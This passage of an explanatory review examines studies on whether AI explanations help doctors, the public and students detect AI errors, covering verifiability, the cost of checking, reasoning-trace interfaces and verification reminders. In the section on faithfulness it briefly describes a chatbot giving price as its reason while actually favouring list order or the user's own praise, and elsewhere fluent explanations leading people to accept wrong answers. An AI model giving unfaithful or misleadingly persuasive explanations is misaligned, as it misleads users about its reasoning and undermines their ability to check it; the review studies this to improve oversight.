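Experience seemed to matter little within the sample. The pattern was broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field. Specialists diagnosing cases from their own subspecialty scored 13.0 points higher with the step-by-step explanation than without AI, 7.9 points higher with the single diagnosis and 3.7 points higher with the list, close to the gains for the whole sample. But even the least experienced participants were licensed physicians specialising in radiology, so the experiment can't show whether a patient or a medical student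 would have gained less.

The radiologists rated the three kinds of output as about equally helpful but were more accurate with one of them, so their ratings were not a guide to which one worked best.

### Experts and novices compared

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave the same kinds of explanation to people with and without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public to say whether pictures showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each picture. Both groups saw predictions from an AI system that was right about four times in five. Some participants saw only the prediction and how confident the system was, while others also saw a heat map, similar pictures or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process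 images.

The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people saw the AI's output.

| Group and cases | Prediction only | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public, all pictures | +4.8 | +7.7 |
| Public, AI right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| Public, AI wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Physicians, four main diseases | +25.8 | +17.7 |

Members of the public followed the AI more when they saw a written explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. Because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 pictures, they did slightly better with the explanation, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The people with the least knowledge therefore had the most to gain from explanations when the AI was right and the most to lose when it was wrong.

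Physicians improved less with a written explanation than with the prediction alone. In an MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. The averages support this, but the 8-point difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = .27).

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician could also replace a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis without any change in accuracy.

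The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They classed as deferential any participant who got cases right only when the AI did. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = .037). This measure has a similar weakness, since it also counts people who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the cases it got wrong.

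Written explanations helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among the public, written explanations made confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that the difference arises because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas people with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence. But knowledge may protect people less if they see the AI's answer before forming a view. When physicians saw the prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first.

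Some other research suggests that experts are harder to mislead. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. In another study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. But expertise is not a reliable defence. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment often abandoned correct answers when a cited text seemed to support a wrong one. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

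The evidence that experts gain more from good explanations is weaker still. Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning, but the primary care physicians did no better with written explanations. This may be because the radiologists were working in their own field, while the physicians, though experienced, could seldom identify the skin diseases in the pictures. Years in medicine are therefore a poor measure of how well a doctor knows the task.

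Experience may not predict who benefits from explanations, even among specialists working in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists used an AI system (not a language model) with and without explanations. The improvement from explanations was unrelated to their experience (a correlation of −0.08). According to the journal version, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse with explanations.

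How an explanation is written may affect whether prior knowledge helps. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations help people learn a strategy. Learners who started out stronger benefited from brief explanations by human experts that stated the main rule. Longer explanations from a language model were no better than learning without explanations, although other language models had rated them highly. These subgroup comparisons were exploratory, so they are only weak evidence that people with more knowledge need shorter explanations.

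## What makes an explanation checkable, and which designs help?

An explanation's value may depend more on how easily the reader can check it than on the reader's experience. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. To be useful, it has to make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone.

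Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person asks an AI whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. If the person sees only this answer, they must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may involve many wrong turns, but checking one takes only as long as following it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

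Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that she probably has rheumatoid arthritis, because her joints are stiff in the morning and both hands hurt. She can't confirm the diagnosis from these facts, even if they are true and the explanation sounds sensible, because other conditions cause the same symptoms. She needs an examination and perhaps a blood test, as she would without the explanation.

The same kind of explanation can be checkable for one question and not for another. A path to one exit would not show which of three exits is closest, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the critic liked the film, because the complaints may come later.

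A perfect check would be very valuable. Suppose someone can always tell whether the AI is right and solves the problem alone whenever it is wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's own, then:

Accuracy with a perfect check = p + (1 − p) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and together they reach 82%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would reach 98%, which is better than the person could do by working alone or by accepting every answer. This calculation assumes that people do as well on the problems the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is probably optimistic.

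Fok and Weld also list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not, in their judgment, allow verification, and people working with the AI failed to outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and people with the AI outperformed both. In the other three, people with the AI also outperformed both, but they had done so without explanations too.

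This pattern is less convincing because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. One of the five successes, a study of trivia questions, is also disputed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had counted it among the studies where the AI would have done better alone, and Fok and Weld were both co-authors of that paper.

### When checking is worth the effort

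Even a checkable explanation is useful only if someone checks it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They set out this idea in words, but a simple version can be written as an inequality. A person checks when:

q × d × L > c

- q is how likely the person thinks it is that the answer is wrong.
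- d is the chance that a check would find and correct the mistake.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer.
- c is the cost of checking, including time and effort.

Suppose a small club's treasurer asks a chatbot to add up a year's receipts. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the total is wrong, a mistake would cost the club $100, and a check would catch 80% of mistakes. Checking is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $100, or $8. If she values her time at $20 an hour and adding up the receipts again would take half an hour, a check costs $10, so she accepts the total without checking. If the chatbot lists every receipt in order, she can check the list in six minutes, which costs $2, so she checks it.

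An explanation can also lead people to check less, even when it makes checking easier. If a polished list convinces her that the chance of a mistake is only 2%, checking is worth $1.60, and she won't spend even six minutes on it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

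The highlighted path made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It had no clear effect in the smallest mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, or in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did without an explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but took much more work to check.

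Making mistakes more obvious helped further. In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, though, and few real systems can mark their own mistakes.

In another experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. The AI had been wrong one time in five during practice, so a perfect check was worth about 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At the study's base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants would earn 0.2 cents in less than a second and 10 cents in about 30 seconds.

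The experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking is easier or more rewarding. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the simulated AI's path always exposed its mistake. A language model's explanation may leave out the faulty step or give a plausible reason for it. Participants had also practised with feedback, so they knew the AI could be wrong.

If people do make this trade-off, accepting a wrong answer is not always a mistake in judgement. Fok and Weld describe someone who is right 60% of the time and consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If this person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion when it is wrong, this is overreliance by the usual definition. Fok and Weld would call it appropriate, because the AI was far more likely to be right. Their definition is fairer to the individual, but researchers who want to know whether an explanation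 helps people spot mistakes still have to count the wrong answers people accept.

### Reasons as a sign of competence

People may also assume a system is competent because it gives reasons, or because those reasons are easy to read, without considering whether to check them. This is a poor way to judge language models, which are fluent even when they are wrong. It is sensible with human experts, since someone who knows nothing about tax law will struggle to explain it fluently. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

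The two accounts make different predictions about explanations that are too hard to check. If people only weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, such an explanation should make no difference. If they take it as a sign of competence, they should accept more wrong answers. The written directions in the maze experiments made no difference, which favours the first account. But this is a weak test of the second, because a long list of left and right turns does little to suggest competence.

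Bansal and colleagues' experiment is a better test, because some of its explanations were persuasive prose. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering LSAT questions. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and an argument of up to two sentences for the LSAT questions. One of the researchers had adapted these arguments from a test-preparation book or written them in the same style.

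Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The AI alone was right 84% of the time, and people without help were right 82% of the time.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later experiments found the same pattern with language models.

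The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation were about 5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This fits the cost-benefit account, because checking was easy.

Checking an answer to an LSAT question can take almost as much thought as solving the problem. When it does, people have little reason to check and may go by how convincing the argument sounds. Bansal and colleagues' test was also severe because a researcher deliberately wrote a good argument for each wrong option, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong answer sometimes contradicts itself.

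They also tried explaining the AI's top two choices, but only when its confidence in the first was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain recommendations, as one might expect from the research on two-sided explanations, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A person who rejects an answer to an LSAT question still has to find the right one among the other three.

Both accounts are probably partly right. People can use an explanation to catch mistakes when checking it is quick, as the mazes show, but a convincing argument can mislead them when checking takes longer, as it did with the LSAT questions. Neither experiment varied fluency while keeping the content the same, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from polished writing.

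### When an explanation has to be faithful

A reader can check a valid proof no matter how the model arrived at its answer, as with the earlier multiplication of 17 by 24. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters more that people can verify an explanation than that it is faithful.

A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model, which multiplies many inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. A list of all the weights describes exactly how the model reached its answer, but nobody could realistically use it to decide whether the answer was right.

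Claims about why a model gave an answer are different, because they are true only if they are faithful. Suppose a chatbot recommends a supplier and gives price as its only reason. The buyer can check whether this supplier is the cheapest, but she can't tell from the explanation whether price was the reason. The model might have written the same explanation after favouring the first name on the list or the supplier she had already praised. To find out, she would have to change the order of the list or remove her praise, ask again many times and see whether the recommendation changed.

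Reasoning traces often mix the two kinds of claim. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, show a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how much more money a girl needs for a $100 wallet. She has $50 and will get $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she needs another $5. The model then writes that it will double-check, repeats the sum and gets the same result from an equation. A reader can verify the sum and the equation, but not whether the second calculation made the model more confident or influenced the answer.

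Faithfulness therefore matters most to people who want to know how a model will behave in other cases. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help users learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time, and help developers find faults in it.

### Four ways to redesign a reasoning trace

If people check more when it takes less effort, a better layout might help them find mistakes in a model's reasoning. Researchers have tested several alternatives to showing the reasoning as a long block of text.

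In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) turned solutions to school mathematics problems into three interactive formats. The first showed the steps one at a time with important numbers in colour, the second looked like a short computer program, and the third was a graph with arrows between the quantities. All three put the problem and a summary of its facts beside the solution.

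In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click a step to see which earlier steps it depended on, or correct a step and have the model redo the rest.

Felder and colleagues' ReTrace divides a trace into phases, such as defining the problem and verifying the answer. Another language model labels and summarises the phases, and readers can open each one to see the original text. The tool has two layouts, one with a block for each phase and one with a timeline.

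*Interactive Reasoning* describes Hippo, a tool that arranges a trace as a tree of topics. Users can add, edit or delete topics before the model writes its answer, and the tool sometimes stops to ask them for information.

The table compares each design with a plain-text version of the reasoning.

| Design | People | Judged solutions or answers correctly | Ratings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
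| Coloured steps, program or graph | 125 | 81–86%, against 74% | Better overall | No significant difference |
| Self-contained steps | 80 | 62%, against 68% (not significant) | Easier to use and more useful | Not reported |
| Phases with summaries | 18 | 16 or 17 of 18, against 17 of 18 | Easier to use | No significant difference |
| Editable tree | 16 | Not tested | More control and understanding | Not reported |

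Only Zhou and colleagues found that a new design helped people detect errors. University students each judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any they thought was wrong. The graph did best, at 85.6%, but not significantly better than the other two interactive formats.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Students could therefore have done better with the new formats simply by becoming more suspicious. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment barely tested whether they would accept good reasoning.

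The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing. Students identified it 66.1% of the time with plain text, 79.3% with coloured steps, 80.1% with the program and 85.2% with the graph. All three improvements over plain text were statistically significant. The solutions had four to seven steps, so general suspicion would not have been enough to find the faulty one. However, the paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, so at least some of these are probably misprints.

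Plain step-by-step solutions did best in Lim and colleagues' experiment, though participants could compare formats. Zhou and colleagues' interactive versions combined several features, so their experiment can't show whether the colours, the summary or the layout helped.

Schröppel's results are a reason not to judge a design by its ratings. On seven-point scales, people with the self-contained steps gave higher scores than people with plain text for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). Trust was about the same. But each person judged two right and two wrong answers, so the accuracy figures imply that discrimination between them was lower with the self-contained steps (24 points) than with plain text (36 points).

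In Schröppel's figures, only 13 of the 37 people with the new design recognised at least one of the two mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain text. This gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the design helped. One possible cause is that the new traces were about three times as long, with self-contained steps that repeated information ordinary reasoning leaves out. Each step may have been easier to check while the whole solution took more effort to check.

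The type of mistake may also have mattered. Zhou and colleagues used solutions with planted errors, and participants could expect to find many of them, while Schröppel used mistakes that a language model had made. A model can misread a question and then calculate everything correctly, and dividing the calculation into steps does little to reveal that kind of mistake.

ReTrace helped people understand the reasoning, but its study was not a good test of whether they could catch mistakes. Each of the 18 participants judged one answer in each format, and nearly all of them were right every time. People could answer one of the three questions without reading a trace, since it only asked how many clips someone sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second.

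Participants did write better summaries of the model's strategy with ReTrace, typically scoring 1.5 out of 2 with either of its layouts, compared with 1 for the raw trace. They also estimated much more accurately how much of the trace the model had spent on verification, but the tool showed them this figure. Verification and refinement together took up 65% of the steps in one of the three traces and 88% in another, and several participants were surprised by how much the model repeated itself. A clear overview can show readers which parts they can skip, though a mistake in the summary could lead them to skip the wrong part.

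Hippo's users worked on personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents struggle with their finances. These have no correct answer, so the experiment couldn't measure error detection. On a seven-point scale, users rated their awareness of the model's assumptions at an average of 4.69 with editable plain text and 6.25 with the tree. Their average confidence in their own decision was also higher with the tree, at 6.06 compared with 5.06. Seven users became more cautious about the model's answer and seven became less cautious.

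The tool may still have made it easier to check a model's assumptions about the user. A model that gives personal advice has to make assumptions about the user's budget, family or preferences, and the user can easily correct them. Hippo prompted participants directly for such details, and everyone responded. Participants rarely changed the reasoning unless prompted, even though editing was easy. Eleven of the 16 also said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning in ordinary use.

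### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

A simpler approach is to leave the explanation mostly as it is and encourage people to think about it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was deliberately good in some cases and bad in others.

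One group saw an ordinary answer with an explanation. Another saw the same text with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an explanation without the final answer, so participants had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when their first answer differed from it.

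| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The highlighting and the missing answer significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice, but people also followed less of the good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between avoiding bad advice and following good advice. It also made people's confidence rise less after they followed bad advice than after they followed good advice.

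But the evidence for the reminder is weak. The result depends on two LSAT questions, and participants' final accuracy did not differ significantly between versions. Bo and colleagues also compared each change with the ordinary explanation on the bean jars, using three definitions of following advice. That makes 12 comparisons of the balance between good and bad advice. Only one was significant (p = .04), and one such result could easily occur by chance.

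On the bean jars, leaving out the final answer mainly led more people to ignore the advice. The share who moved their estimate at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants had to finish the calculation themselves to get the model's number, and this version took them nearly twice as long relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some may have decided it wasn't worth the effort, which would fit the cost-benefit account.

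Highlighting low-probability words doesn't reliably identify doubtful claims. A model may split its probability between "roughly" and "about" in a true sentence, or assign a high probability to a false date. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw the ordinary version, and said it gave them less confidence.

A reminder is easy to add and quick to read, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is wrong. Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may not last, since people can learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.
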